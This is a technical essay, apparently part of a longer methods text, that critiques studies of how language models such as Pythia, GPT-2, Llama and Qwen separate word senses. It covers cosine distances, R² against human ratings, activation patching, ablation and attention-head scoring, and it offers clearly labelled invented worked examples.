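The head behaves the same way in all four cells. When the cue is two tokens, the head attends only to the second, and the first counts as 0 in the average. When the target is two tokens, the second attends to the first instead of the cue. Tokenizers tend to split rare words, so a rare cue will look less important than a common one. If one sense has rarer cues, the head will appear to treat the two senses differently.

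Adding up the scores over the cue's pieces would fix the top row but not the bottom one. A split target is also a problem for the vectors, because the model computes the first piece's vector before it has the rest of the word. The simplest solution is to use only single-token words.

That reduces the number of usable items. Scott and colleagues began with 190 homonym pairs and checked them separately for each model, which left between 156 and 167. For activation patching, they also needed the target to fall at the same token position in both sentences, which left only 66 pairs for GPT-2, 74 for Llama and 86 for Qwen. The remaining words differ between models, so a comparison of GPT-2 with Qwen is partly a comparison of different words.

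Besides filtering by tokenization, they dropped pairs for which the model's next-token predictions were too similar in the two contexts. This is reasonable for a study of where in the network the model separates senses, since such a study needs pairs that the model does separate. But the remaining pairs can't show how often the model separates two senses, because the pairs it failed to separate were removed.

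### Targets that change their part of speech

Many of Scott and colleagues' pairs differ in grammar as well as in meaning. For example, "bear" is a noun in "The big brown bear catches salmon well" and a verb in "She could not bear the heavy weight". Their other targets include "can" (the tin and the auxiliary verb) and "train" (the vehicle and the exercise). A model could give the two instances of "bear" very different vectors based on part of speech alone. Its predictions would also differ, because a verb like "catches" can follow the noun, while the verb needs an object. If a researcher patches one "bear" into the other sentence and the predictions change, the patch may have transferred the part of speech rather than the sense.

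Their control with reordered sentences does not cover this possibility, because "cat" stays a noun when it moves from subject to object. A better control would use words that change part of speech but keep nearly the same meaning, such as "She took a walk" and "She can walk". Reporting the noun–noun pairs separately would also help.

Grammar can resolve much of a word's ambiguity. In *The Grammar of Sense*, Wilks and Stevenson (1996) argued that programs could label senses in running text with far less effort than people had believed, and they tested how much of the relevant information a word's part of speech already contains. Yarowsky compared only senses with the same part of speech. Trott and Bergen did too, except for one pair they included to catch inattentive participants. It paired the noun "rose" with the verb "rose", and the correct answer was "totally unrelated".

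### Solving the task from half the input

A set of sentences can also fail because the target or the context is enough on its own. Liu and colleagues turned this into a measurement. They trained BERT on each dataset four times: on the full input, on the target word alone, on the context with the target masked, and with everything masked, so that it could learn only how common each answer was. From the scores $M$ they computed a context bias and a target-word bias:

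$$B_{\text{context}} = \frac{M_{\text{context}} - M_{\text{labels}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{labels}}}, \qquad B_{\text{word}} = \frac{M_{\text{word}} - M_{\text{labels}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{labels}}}$$

Suppose a model gets 70% right with the full input, 68% with the target masked and 50% with everything masked. The context bias is then (68 − 50)/(70 − 50), or 0.9, so 90% of what the model learned from the input is available without the target. We subtract the 50% because the model can score that well from the labels alone. Without the subtraction, a ratio like 68/70 would suggest a strong context bias even in a model that had learned very little.

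Most of the datasets were strongly biased toward either the context or the target word. Traditional sense disambiguation and most WiC-style tasks were heavily biased toward context. Tasks in which the model has to find the right encyclopedia entry for a name were biased toward the target, and in the medical domain models did best with the target alone. People who took four of the tests showed the same biases much more weakly, and they generally needed both the word and its context to do well. A high score from BERT therefore did not mean that it had combined the two as a person would.

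In RAW-C, the target word alone provides little information. All six "bat" pairs have the same target, so it cannot show which pairs share a sense. At most, a predictor that saw only the target could learn that pairs with a homonym like "bat" get lower ratings on average than pairs with a polyseme like "lamb".

Context is the greater concern because the cue is nearly the only thing that changes. Pythia has no mask token like BERT's, but a researcher could replace the target with a neutral noun and compare "He saw a wooden thing" with "He saw a furry thing". If the distances between the two instances of "thing" predict the human ratings for "bat" just as well as the distances at "bat" itself do, the experiment has measured how different the cues are rather than how the model combines them with "bat". The distances at "thing" will inevitably predict the ratings to some extent, since "wooden"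 suggests an object whatever noun follows it. The useful measure is how much the real target improves the predictions.

### A checklist for a new set of sentences

1. Choose targets that keep the same part of speech and inflection in both senses. Add words with one sense, such as "pork", in the same sentence frames.
2. Write at least two cues for each sense, so that some pairs change the cue but not the sense. Choose cues of similar frequency for the two senses.
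3. Put the cue before the target if the model works from left to right. Then compute the distance at the target for every different-sense pair. A distance of zero at every layer means that the cue comes too late.
4. Compare the tokens before the cue as well, including "a" and "an".
5. Run each sentence through each model's own tokenizer and keep targets and cues that are single tokens. When comparing models, report results on the words that all of them share.
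6. Vary the cue's position and its part of speech independently. "They marinated lamb" has a verb directly before the target, and "They marinated the tender lamb" moves the same verb further away, though "tender" may then act as a second cue.
7. Repeat the measurement with a neutral noun as the target, to see how much the cues explain by themselves.
8. Settle the list before looking at the model's predictions. If a filter has to use them, report how many pairs it removed.
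9. Collect human ratings for each version of a sentence, since new wording may change how related the two senses seem.

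## Measuring whether the model has separated the senses

To measure how well a model separates the senses of a word such as "lamb", Rivière and Trott run both sentences of a pair through the model, take the target word's vector from each at one layer, and compute the cosine distance between the two vectors. They repeat this for all 504 noun pairs in RAW-C and fit a straight line that predicts the human relatedness ratings from the distances. They use R², the share of the variance in the ratings that the line explains, as their measure of the model's disambiguation performance at that layer.

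### Six pairs worked through

The distances and ratings in this table are invented. They stand for the six "bat" pairs at one layer of an imaginary model.

| Cues in the pair | Sense | Cosine distance (invented) | Human rating, 1–5 (invented) | Rating the line predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit, furry | same | 0.10 | 5 | 4.5 |
| wooden, baseball | same | 0.20 | 4 | 3.2 |
| fruit, wooden | different | 0.20 | 2 | 3.2 |
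| fruit, baseball | different | 0.30 | 1 | 1.8 |
| furry, wooden | different | 0.30 | 2 | 1.8 |
| furry, baseball | different | 0.40 | 1 | 0.5 |

The best-fitting line is rating = 5.9 − 13.6 × distance, so larger distances go with lower ratings, as they should. To get R², we compare the line's errors with the spread of the ratings $r_i$ around their mean $\bar r$, which is 2.5:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \hat r_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2} = 1 - \frac{3.27}{13.5} \approx 0.76$$

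Nearly two thirds of the remaining error comes from the two pairs at distance 0.20. The line predicts the same rating for both, although the imaginary raters gave one a 4 and the other a 2. A straight line can also predict impossible ratings, like the 0.5 in the last row.

Halving every distance would make the line twice as steep but leave R² at 0.76. R² therefore reflects how the pairs compare with each other at one layer, not how far apart the senses are overall, so a layer with tightly bunched vectors can score as well as one with widely spread vectors. R² would also stay the same if the relationship ran the other way, with related uses further apart, so it's worth checking that the slope is negative.

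A model can get a high R² by separating same-sense pairs from different-sense pairs, without capturing degrees of relatedness. Suppose it gave both same-sense pairs a distance of 0.10 and all four different-sense pairs a distance of 0.30. R² would rise to 0.89, although the distances would no longer distinguish pairs rated 1 from pairs rated 2. This separation alone produces a lower R² in RAW-C, where ratings of different-sense pairs vary more. Recomputing R² on only the different-sense pairs would show how much of a model's score comes from the separation.

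### Choosing a layer

The procedure gives one R² per layer, so six values for Pythia-14M and 24 for Pythia-410M. Reporting only the highest overstates the model's performance, because the highest value is partly due to chance, and this effect grows with the number of layers. With 504 independent pairs, a layer whose distances were unrelated to the ratings would still get an R² of about 0.002 by chance, and the best of 24 such layers would get about 0.01. The pairs are not independent, since the six pairs for a word share four sentences, so the real inflation could be larger, but it is still unlikely to explain much of a score like 0.5.

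A researcher can avoid the problem by using half of the words to choose the layer and reporting R² on the other half. The split has to be by word, because splitting by pair would put the same sentences in both halves.

Rivière and Trott tracked each model through training at the layer that did best at the end, which was layer 3 for 14M and layer 24 for 410M. This keeps the comparison consistent but favours the final checkpoint, since another layer may have done better earlier. They also tried using the best layer at each checkpoint, and the resulting curves correlated with the fixed-layer ones at between 0.96 and 1. The one visible difference was in 14M, whose performance at layer 3 dipped between steps 5000 and 50,000, while the curve using the best layer at each step was somewhat smoother. Some of the dip may come from information moving between layers rather than from the model getting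 worse.

### Pythia's scores by size and over training

At the end of training, R² was 0.15 for Pythia-14M, 0.524 for 410M and 0.598 for 6.9B, the best of the nine models. The largest model, 12B, scored slightly lower than 6.9B, at about 0.57, based on Rivière and Trott's report that 410M reached 92% of 12B's score. They estimate an average gain of 0.16 for each tenfold increase in parameters, but the gain was much larger among the smaller models. It works out at about 0.25 per tenfold increase between 14M and 410M, and about 0.06 between 410M and 6.9B.

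Larger models don't always perform better. *Bidirectional Transformer Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words in Context* (Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott, 2024) tested BERT-style models and found no correlation between size and performance in Spanish, unlike in English.

None of the Pythia models reached the human figure of 0.64, the average agreement among the people who rated the pairs. That figure is close to 0.62, the square of the 0.79 correlation that Trott and Bergen found between one participant and the average of the others. If Rivière and Trott calculated their figure in a similar way, 0.64 describes a typical individual and is not a ceiling for models. The average of a dozen people's ratings is less noisy than any one person's, so a model could in principle beat 0.64 without understanding "lamb" better than people do.

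The scores rose unevenly during training, with sharp increases at steps 1000 and 2000, after the models had processed 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. By step 2000, about 1.4% of the way through training, 14M was already close to its final score of 0.15, while the larger models kept improving well after that. The exact timing is uncertain because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1000 or between steps 1000 and 2000, so a fairly smooth climb would also look like two jumps.

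### Distances and predictions in three other models

Scott and colleagues asked at which layers a model separates two uses of the same word, and they used no human ratings. They followed word pairs through GPT-2-Small (117 million parameters), Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, computing the cosine distance between the target's two vectors at each layer. They also used the logit lens, which takes the matrix that normally turns a model's last vector into next-token scores and applies it to an earlier vector. This shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

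To compare the predictions for the two sentences, they used a measure called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model gives the next token $w$ a probability of $p(w)$ in one sentence and $q(w)$ in the other, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_{w} p(w)\,\bigl[\ln p(w) - \ln q(w)\bigr]$$

It is 0 when the predictions are identical and grows without limit as $q$ gives less and less probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. Some of Llama's values were infinite, so for Llama and Qwen the table gives median ranks between 0 and 1. All the figures are for homonyms.

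| Model | Distance: early, middle, late layers | KL divergence: early, middle, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small (means) | 0.069, 0.215, 0.167 | 2.08, 10.70, 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (medians) | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | rank 0.14, 0.46, 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (medians) | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | rank 0.14, 0.53, 0.89 |

In all three models, the two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partway back together, while the predictions diverged most in the late layers. Polysemes such as "mouse" (the rodent and the computer device) followed the same pattern. Qwen deviated slightly, as its distance rose again to 0.50 in the last layer. Scott and colleagues also compared the raw next-token scores by cosine distance. These also moved back together in Llama and Qwen, but kept moving apart in GPT-2.

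They conclude that late layers still distinguish the senses, but in a form that cosine distance captures poorly. This is compatible with Pythia-410M getting its best R² at its last layer, because R² stays the same if all the distances in a layer shrink by about the same factor.

The KL figures need some caution. All three models normally rescale the final vector to a roughly standard length before converting it into predictions. Scott and colleagues describe applying the matrix to the intermediate vectors but don't mention rescaling. If they left it out, part of the rise in KL divergence could come from vectors growing longer with depth, as they commonly do. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens, with scores of 1 and 0 in one sentence and 0 and 1 in the other, the KL divergence is 0.46. Multiplying every score by 10 raises it to about 10 but leaves the cosine distance unchanged. Some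 late-layer predictions gave nearly all the probability to a single token, which would be odd after "The bank", but overlong vectors would produce this.

Early predictions may also mean different things in different models. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) measures how many of a layer's top guesses are English words, and reports that the number varies widely between layers, in patterns that differ strikingly from model to model. The middle layers of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, mostly produced rare character sequences or strings of punctuation. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens can be brittle for some models.

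### Whether the middle-layer peak is about meaning

The two uses of "bank" may be furthest apart in the middle layers because the model separates senses there, or because any change of context has its largest effect there. Same-sense pairs would help decide between these explanations, but Scott and colleagues had none. *Lost in Context* (2022) reports that in BERT, XLNet and related models, even uses of a word in the same sense were less similar in the middle layers than in the lower ones, and became more similar again in the higher layers. The raw distance between two uses could therefore peak in the middle layers even if the model does not separate senses there.

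Scott and colleagues ran their control with reordered sentences, such as "The mouse chased the cat", only on Llama. These are the median distances for all three groups of layers, with the difference added:

| Layers | Homonyms | Reordered words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.483 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| Middle | 0.546 | 0.223 | 0.323 |
| Late | 0.482 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

Scott and colleagues emphasise the gap between the two columns, but the reordered words also peaked in the middle layers. Subtracting the medians gives a gap that is largest in the early layers and shrinks from there. This method is crude, but it suggests that much of Llama's middle-layer peak reflects general sensitivity to context.

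The control may be too weak. The test statistics imply about 180 word comparisons per layer from 56 sentence pairs. That is roughly three words per pair, so the comparisons probably included words other than the two that trade places. In "I put the dishes in the cabinet" and "I put the cabinet in the dishes", the words up to "put" are the same, so the distance at "put" must be zero. Including such words would lower the control's median and make the homonyms look more exceptional.

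The result for Llama can't rule out an effect of position in GPT-2, because the two models encode position differently. GPT-2 adds a position vector directly to each token's embedding, so moving a word changes its vector before any context comes in. Llama instead encodes position inside the attention computation.

In *Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models*, Ma, Xie and colleagues (2025) built the missing comparison into their measure. They used 100 homonyms per language, with two senses per homonym and ten sentences per sense. They computed the average similarity between uses in the same sense and between uses in different senses, corrected both averages for the similarity of randomly chosen words, and subtracted the different-sense average from the same-sense average. They call the result the D-score and report it in degrees.

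On this measure, the best depth varied by model. For English, GPT-2 peaked at layer 9 of 12 (score 9.57) and Llama-3.2-3B at layer 6 of 28 (16.86). Layer 6 is in the early group in Scott and colleagues' analysis, which is consistent with the subtraction above. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study with a similar result for Llama-2, where information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32.

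DeBERTa-v3-large, a bidirectional model with 434 million parameters, scored 25.32, while none of the left-to-right models exceeded 17, even those about 16 times its size. Ma and colleagues see this as an advantage of the architecture. But they do not mention requiring the cue to come before the homonym, so some of the advantage may come from cues after the homonym, which left-to-right models cannot use when they process that word.

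They also found that a homonym's senses separate more when they differ in part of speech, as with "fly" (the insect and the verb). In English, this effect was almost always strongest at an earlier layer than the one with the best overall score. Mixing noun–verb pairs with noun–noun pairs could therefore increase the distances and shift the layer where they peak.

### Patching the target

In their second experiment, Scott and colleagues copied the target word's vector at one layer from one sentence into the other, then ran the remaining layers. They measured what fraction of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the sentence that supplied the vector. For homonyms, the overlap was 0.23–0.34 when they copied the vector at early layers, 0.66–0.79 at middle layers and 0.95–0.97 at late layers.

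Their other score is the KL divergence of the patched predictions from the patched sentence's original predictions, divided by the divergence of the patched predictions from the source sentence's predictions. It exceeds 1 when the patched predictions are closer to the source sentence's predictions than to the original ones. In GPT-2 and Llama, the median score rose from below 0.15 in early layers to at least 600 in late ones.

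Scott and colleagues say that they patched the target, but they do not say at which token they read the predictions. The only plausible answer is the target itself, because the overlap rose to about 95% in the last layers. If they had read the predictions at the end of the sentence, the overlap would have fallen in those layers, since no attention remains after the last layer to carry a change from the target to later words.

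The late-layer figure is much less informative than it looks, because the model computes its predictions at the target from the target's last vector. Replacing that vector replaces the predictions, whatever information the vector contains. Copying the vector for "table" into the place of "lamb" would work just as well. The late-layer result confirms that the two vectors still differ in ways that affect the output, but the difference between the original predictions already showed that.

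The middle layers are more interesting because most of the top predictions there followed the patched vector, even though later layers could still attend to the original sentence's earlier words. The early-layer overlap of 0.23–0.34 may not be an effect of patching. Scott and colleagues accepted only pairs whose unpatched predictions overlapped by less than 0.4, so the predictions could already have overlapped that much.

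If the predictions come from the target, a cue after it can't affect them. "The viral infection spreads very rapidly" and "The viral video spreads on Twitter" are identical up to and including "viral", and the pair failed the filter for all three models. The pairs that passed must differ somewhere before the target, but Scott and colleagues did not keep the type or position of the cue constant. For example, "The steep bank holds the water" has an adjective directly before the target, whereas in "She will train for the marathon", the words before "train" indicate little more than that a verb is coming.

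A bigger problem is that a patch may transfer the target's part of speech rather than its sense, as with "bear" earlier. This could affect about three quarters of the homonym pairs that passed the filter for GPT-2, including the pair "Please read my book about science" and "Please help me book a flight".

The filter probably contributed to this imbalance, since changing the grammar is an easy way to get very different predictions. "The brown bat hangs upside down" and "The wooden bat hits balls hard", which closely resemble the RAW-C sentences, did not pass the filter for any of the models.

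### Removing a layer

In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the activations of one layer to zero and measured how much the separation shrank in the layers after it. They never zeroed the first few layers, because removing those would damage almost everything.

In GPT-2, removing any layer in the first half of the network eliminated nearly all the distance between the two uses, while removing a late layer reduced it by about 10%. Qwen behaved similarly, with reductions near 100% until about layer 30 and around 5% in late layers. In Llama, removing a layer reduced the distances by only 4–14%, but removing any layer reduced the KL divergence by at least 95%.

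It is hard to tell how much of this concerns disambiguation. Scott and colleagues describe zeroing the residual stream, which contains the output of all previous layers, and not only what the chosen layer adds. If so, a loss of 100% after removing layer 5 doesn't show that layer 5 separates the senses, because the intervention would also have deleted what layers 1 to 4 contributed.

Llama's result may partly be an arithmetic effect. Its late-layer KL values were extremely large and sometimes infinite, so a fall to almost any ordinary value would be a drop of nearly 100%. Scott and colleagues found no clean explanation in the models' architecture, since Llama is closer to Qwen than GPT-2 is. They also did not test the differences between models statistically. Still, the experiment gives a reason not to assume that a layer important in one model has a counterpart at the same relative depth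 in another.

### How cosine distance can mislead

If all of a model's vectors point in roughly the same direction, even unrelated words have a small cosine distance. Researchers call this anisotropy and describe the vectors as lying in a narrow cone. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of 0.02. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine distance of 2, the maximum. The subtraction removes only the component the vectors share, so the difference between them is unchanged.

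A few very large coordinates can have the same effect. The invented attention head described earlier moved the vector for "lamb" to (3, 1.46) in one sentence and (3, −1.46) in the other, a cosine distance of 0.38. If we add a third coordinate with the value 30 in both sentences, the distance falls to 0.005. The food coordinate is still 1.46 in one sentence and −1.46 in the other, so later layers can use it.

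If a coordinate like this grew in late layers, the senses would appear to converge even though no information was lost. Scott and colleagues did not correct their distances for anisotropy. They argue that crowding can't have produced the peak in their distances, because earlier research found that vectors in left-to-right models are most crowded in the middle layers, where the peak occurs. This defence is reasonable, but it relies on averages from other studies. Measuring the distance between random words in the same sentences would be more direct.

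The vectors might also really converge, if information about the word itself returns in later layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear classifiers to identify a token from its vector. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell in the middle, partly recovered later and dropped again near the end. Ait Hou and Hwa's lexical contribution ratio, which is higher when word form outweighs sense, follows a similar course in LLaMA-2-13B, falling from 0.91 at layer 0 to 0.26 at layer 10 and rising to 0.48 at layer 20. But in GPT-2 the ratio was lowest in the last layer, so a return of word information can't explain the late convergence in every model.

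Cosine distance is also uneven as a scale. Going from 0 to 0.02 takes an angle of 11.5 degrees, but going from 0.50 to 0.52 takes only 1.3 degrees more. Ma and colleagues used angles for this reason. The choice of measure also affects R², since a straight line fitted to angles won't have quite the same R² as one fitted to cosine distances. Uniform crowding does less harm to R², because shrinking all distances by the same factor leaves it unchanged. A large coordinate that varies from sentence to sentence for reasons unrelated to sense would still add noise.

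### What a trained classifier adds

A linear classifier trained to predict the sense from the target's vector can put all its weight on the one coordinate that distinguishes the senses. In the example with three coordinates, the sign of the food coordinate would be enough to predict the sense. Scott and colleagues did not train classifiers but suggest doing so in future work.

RAW-C has only four sentences per word, too few to train a separate classifier for each word. A linear classifier can split four vectors with more than a hundred coordinates into almost any two groups, so perfect accuracy on them wouldn't show that the model has separated the senses. With twenty sentences per word, as in Ma and colleagues' data, a researcher can hold some back for testing. The test sentences should contain cues that don't appear in the training sentences, because otherwise the classifier may learn to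 recognise "marinated" and "friendly" rather than the senses of "lamb".

Even with new cues, the information may have carried over from the context. A classifier could probably predict the sense of "lamb" from the vector for "marinated", before the model has reached the ambiguous word. *Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of word representations, tests for this carry-over by predicting the pattern at a word from the model's state just before it. The earlier context explained 8–21% of the pattern, but up to 44% a quarter of the way through some smaller models. An equivalent test for "lamb" would compare a classifier's accuracy at that word with its accuracy one token earlier.

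A classifier can also find information that the model doesn't express. *Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle et al., 2025) found that models could not reliably identify ambiguous sentences when asked directly, while linear classifiers trained on their internal vectors sometimes exceeded 90% accuracy. A classifier can miss information too. *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that classifiers predicted drug groups almost perfectly from the summed vectors of several tokens but did much worse with single tokens. Poor accuracy at "lamb" therefore wouldn't prove that the model had failed to represent the sense, because the information might be spread over the phrase.

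Marques and colleagues prefer a measure that needs no training. Their toolkit groups uses of a word by the subject of the Wikipedia article they come from, such as "current" in physics and in economics, and computes a silhouette coefficient. If $a$ is a use's average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group, then

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.5$, the coefficient is 0.6. Like the D-score, it counts only distance beyond what is normal within a group. But articles about physics and economics differ in far more than the sense of "current", so the coefficient may partly reflect differences in topic.

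### Which conclusions each measure supports

Predictions are the closest of these measures to what the model does, but the KL divergence adds up differences over the whole vocabulary. A more specific measure would compare the probabilities of words that each fit only one sense. Suppose "tasted" is 20 times as likely as "bleated" after "the marinated lamb", while "bleated" is 5 times as likely as "tasted" after "the friendly lamb". The odds differ by a factor of 100. Both words are past-tense verbs, so grammar can't easily explain the change. The cue alone might still favour one verb, which the researcher can check by replacing "lamb" with a neutral noun.

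| Measure | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance, with same-sense pairs subtracted | The vectors at this layer differ more between senses than a new context alone would explain | Whether the model uses the difference |
| R² with human ratings | Distances are larger for pairs that people consider less related | How far apart the senses are overall |
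| Classifier, tested with new cues | Information that predicts the sense is available at this layer | Whether later layers use it, and whether it was already there before the target |
| Change in sense-specific predictions | The context changes which sense the model's next words fit | Which layer or component is responsible |

Disagreements between the measures can be informative. If the cosine distance between the vectors for the two uses of "lamb" is small at a late layer but a classifier still recovers the sense, the vectors differ along a few directions that barely affect the distance. If the classifier succeeds but the predictions don't change, the vectors may contain information that the model doesn't use to predict the next word, or that it uses only later in the sentence. If the predictions change but the classifier fails, the first thing to check is whether grammar or the cue itself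 caused the change.

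## Finding candidate attention heads and checking them in other training runs

The measures described so far apply to whole layers. One way to look for the individual attention heads that carry information from "marinated" to "lamb" is to find heads that attend from "lamb" to "marinated". Researchers had already tried something similar with translation models, and the attention did not go where they expected.

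### Attention to ambiguous nouns in translation models

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2018), in *An Analysis of Attention Mechanisms*, studied models that translate German into English. Such a model has two stacks of layers. The encoder computes a vector for each token of the German sentence. The decoder writes the English translation word by word, attending to the encoder's vectors. The German noun "Schlange" can mean a snake or a line of people. Tang and colleagues expected the decoder to attend more than usual to the surrounding words when translating such an ambiguous noun, because those words show which sense is meant.

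They measured how much attention the decoder gave to the German word it was translating:

| Model | Ambiguous nouns | All nouns | All whole-word tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Transformer | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

In both models, ambiguous nouns got more attention than other words. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the encoder has already mixed the context into the noun's vector, so the decoder can get the sense from the noun alone. They conclude that attention between encoder and decoder is not the main way these models use context to disambiguate. Accuracy was also higher when the decoder attended more to the noun. That fits their explanation, although part of the pattern comes from nouns that got little attention and that the models left untranslated.

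The transformer's average score of 0.74 for the noun doesn't show how much attention went to the context. Its decoder has eight heads in each of eight layers, and Tang and colleagues averaged only the highest score that any head gave the noun in each layer. The other seven heads could therefore have given extra attention to the context without lowering the 0.74. The recurrent network has a single set of attention scores, so more attention to the noun does mean less for the context. Its scores show no sign of extra attention to context for ambiguous nouns, although they differed from those for nouns in general by only 0.01.

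In one example sentence, the German word "Stelle" can mean a job or a place, and "garantiert" (guarantees) and "Leuten" (people) indicate the first meaning. The decoder's fifth layer attended mostly to the German word that matched the English one. When the decoder produced "job", its eighth layer also attended to "garantiert" and "Leuten".

Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether the encoder's vectors contain the sense of an ambiguous noun. They trained a classifier to judge whether a candidate translation fits the noun in a given sentence. For the German–English transformer, the classifier was 63.2% accurate with the noun's starting embedding, which is the same in every sentence, so the classifier could do no better than learn the most common sense. Accuracy rose to 97.2% with the noun's vector from the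 last encoder layer, and only to 98.3% with vectors from the decoder.

The 97.2% is probably too high. The data contained about seven examples per sentence, one for each candidate translation. Tang and colleagues say they chose the test examples at random, but don't mention keeping a sentence's examples together. If a sentence's examples were split between training and test, the classifier could learn in training that "snake" is right for that sentence and then reject "line" for it in the test. The starting embedding can't identify a sentence, so this would raise only the score for the encoder's vectors. Still, the 2018 transformer translated about 85% of its ambiguous nouns correctly, so much of the information must have been somewhere in the model.

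The 2019 study also examined attention in the encoder, where German words attend to each other. In every layer, ambiguous nouns attended less to themselves, and so more to their context, than nouns in general did. From the second layer on, they also concentrated their attention on fewer words. This comparison isn't enough to support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that self-attention can detect ambiguous nouns. By their figures, the test set had only about 35 different ambiguous nouns, which may differ from other nouns in how common they are or in the sentences they occur in. Either difference could affect attention.

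The two studies are compatible because the 2018 scores are for attention between encoder and decoder, while the 2019 scores are for attention within the encoder. Pythia has a single stack and resembles the encoder more, except that its tokens can't attend to later ones. But the 2018 result could recur between Pythia's layers. Once an early head has moved information from "marinated" to "lamb", a later head can get that information from "lamb", so its attention score for "marinated" may be near zero even if the head depends entirely on the sense of "lamb".

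### Scoring every head in Pythia

Rivière and Trott ran the RAW-C noun sentences through Pythia one at a time and recorded each head's attention score from the target to the cue. They averaged the scores over the sentences and repeated this at every selected checkpoint. They followed the 24 heads of Pythia-14M (six layers of four) through 154 checkpoints and the 384 heads of Pythia-410M through 20.

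In the finished 14M model, Head (3,2), the second head in layer 3, had the highest average score, 0.76. A head that spread its attention evenly over the five words of "She liked the marinated lamb" would give each word 0.20. Rivière and Trott put Head (3,2) about 3.7 standard deviations above the average head. The maximum possible in a group of 24 is 4.7, so this head is far above the rest.

A high score at the end of training says nothing about when the head began to attend to the cue. Rivière and Trott therefore also fitted a regression for each head across the checkpoints:

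$$R^2_c = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, a_{h,c} + \varepsilon_c$$

Here $R^2_c$ is the model's disambiguation performance at checkpoint $c$, $a_{h,c}$ is the average attention score of head $h$ at that checkpoint, and $\varepsilon_c$ is the residual. A positive $\beta_1$ means the model did better at checkpoints where the head attended more to the cue. With so many heads, some would look promising by chance, so the researchers corrected the p-values for the number of tests.

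In 14M, heads (3,2) and (3,1) had strong positive relationships with performance. Both are in layer 3, whose vectors also gave the best R². In 410M, many more heads had unusually high scores. Most were in layers 1 to 4, with a few in layers 22 to 24. The largest positive coefficients were generally in layer 1, though some later layers also had robust relationships.

Ranking heads by the size of their coefficients is risky. Suppose R² rises by 0.5 over training and the scores of two heads rise exactly in step with it. One score goes from 0.10 to 0.60, which gives a coefficient of 1. The other goes from 0.01 to 0.03, which gives a coefficient of 25, although that head hardly ever attends to the cue. Rivière and Trott do not mention rescaling the scores before fitting the regressions. If they didn't, the ranking favours heads that barely changed. Ranking heads by the share of variance they explain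 would avoid this problem, and so would requiring a high final score.

Interpretability researchers often search for heads using scores like the cue score. HeadVis, a tool presented in the online interpretability publication Transformer Circuits Thread, lets them sort heads by several such scores, including an "induction score" for literal copying. Its developers call the induction score a proxy metric. The cue score is also a proxy metric and is a quick way to decide which heads to examine first.

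### Why matching training curves are weak evidence

Most things about a language model improve during training, so two unrelated quantities can rise together. This table contains invented figures for one head at six checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Attention to cue | Change | R² | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | | 0.00 | |
| 2 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 0.01 | +0.01 |
| 3 | 0.35 | +0.05 | 0.05 | +0.04 |
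| 4 | 0.55 | +0.20 | 0.06 | +0.01 |
| 5 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.10 | +0.04 |
| 6 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.11 | +0.01 |

In a regression on the two columns of levels, attention explains 89% of the variance in R². But the two columns of changes have a correlation of −1, meaning that R² gained less when attention gained more. The head looks like an excellent candidate only because both quantities go up.

The same problem could affect the real Pythia results. The logarithm of the training step explains about 85% of the variance in 14M's R². Rivière and Trott write that certain heads account for up to 77% of the variance in "changes in disambiguation performance", but they do not say which model this figure is for. If it is for 14M, the best head predicts performance less well than the number of training steps does. If it is for 410M, it can't be compared directly with the 85%. The word "changes" is also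 misleading, because the regressions they describe use the levels at each checkpoint.

A figure like 77% can arise without a causal link between the two things measured. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) measured 1-back attention, which is attention to the immediately preceding token, in Pythia models of four sizes. The training curves of models of different sizes had an average pairwise correlation of 0.95, so they shared about 90% of their variance. The models were trained separately, so no head in one could have affected another. Their similar training data and design were enough to produce the correlation.

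The spacing of the checkpoints makes this problem worse. Of 14M's 154 checkpoints, 141 come after step 2000, when the model was already close to its final R², so the regression mostly compares a few early checkpoints, where R² was low, with many late ones. Any head whose attention rose between steps 512 and 2000 and then stayed high would fit well. Correcting the p-values for the number of heads doesn't account for this shared trend. Neighbouring checkpoints are also nearly the same model, so 154 of them provide much less evidence than 154 independent observations would.

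Correlating the changes between checkpoints would be a better test, and it would have exposed the invented head. With the existing checkpoints, the result would still depend heavily on the intervals from step 512 to 1000 and from 1000 to 2000, where most of the change happened. Because 14M is small, a researcher could retrain it and save a checkpoint every 20 steps between steps 512 and 2000. If R² began to rise before a head attended to the cue, that head could not have started the rise.

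Two other checks need no new training. One uses the dip in 14M's performance at layer 3 between steps 5,000 and 50,000. A steady upward trend can't produce a dip, so a head whose attention fell and recovered at the same steps would be a much more convincing candidate.

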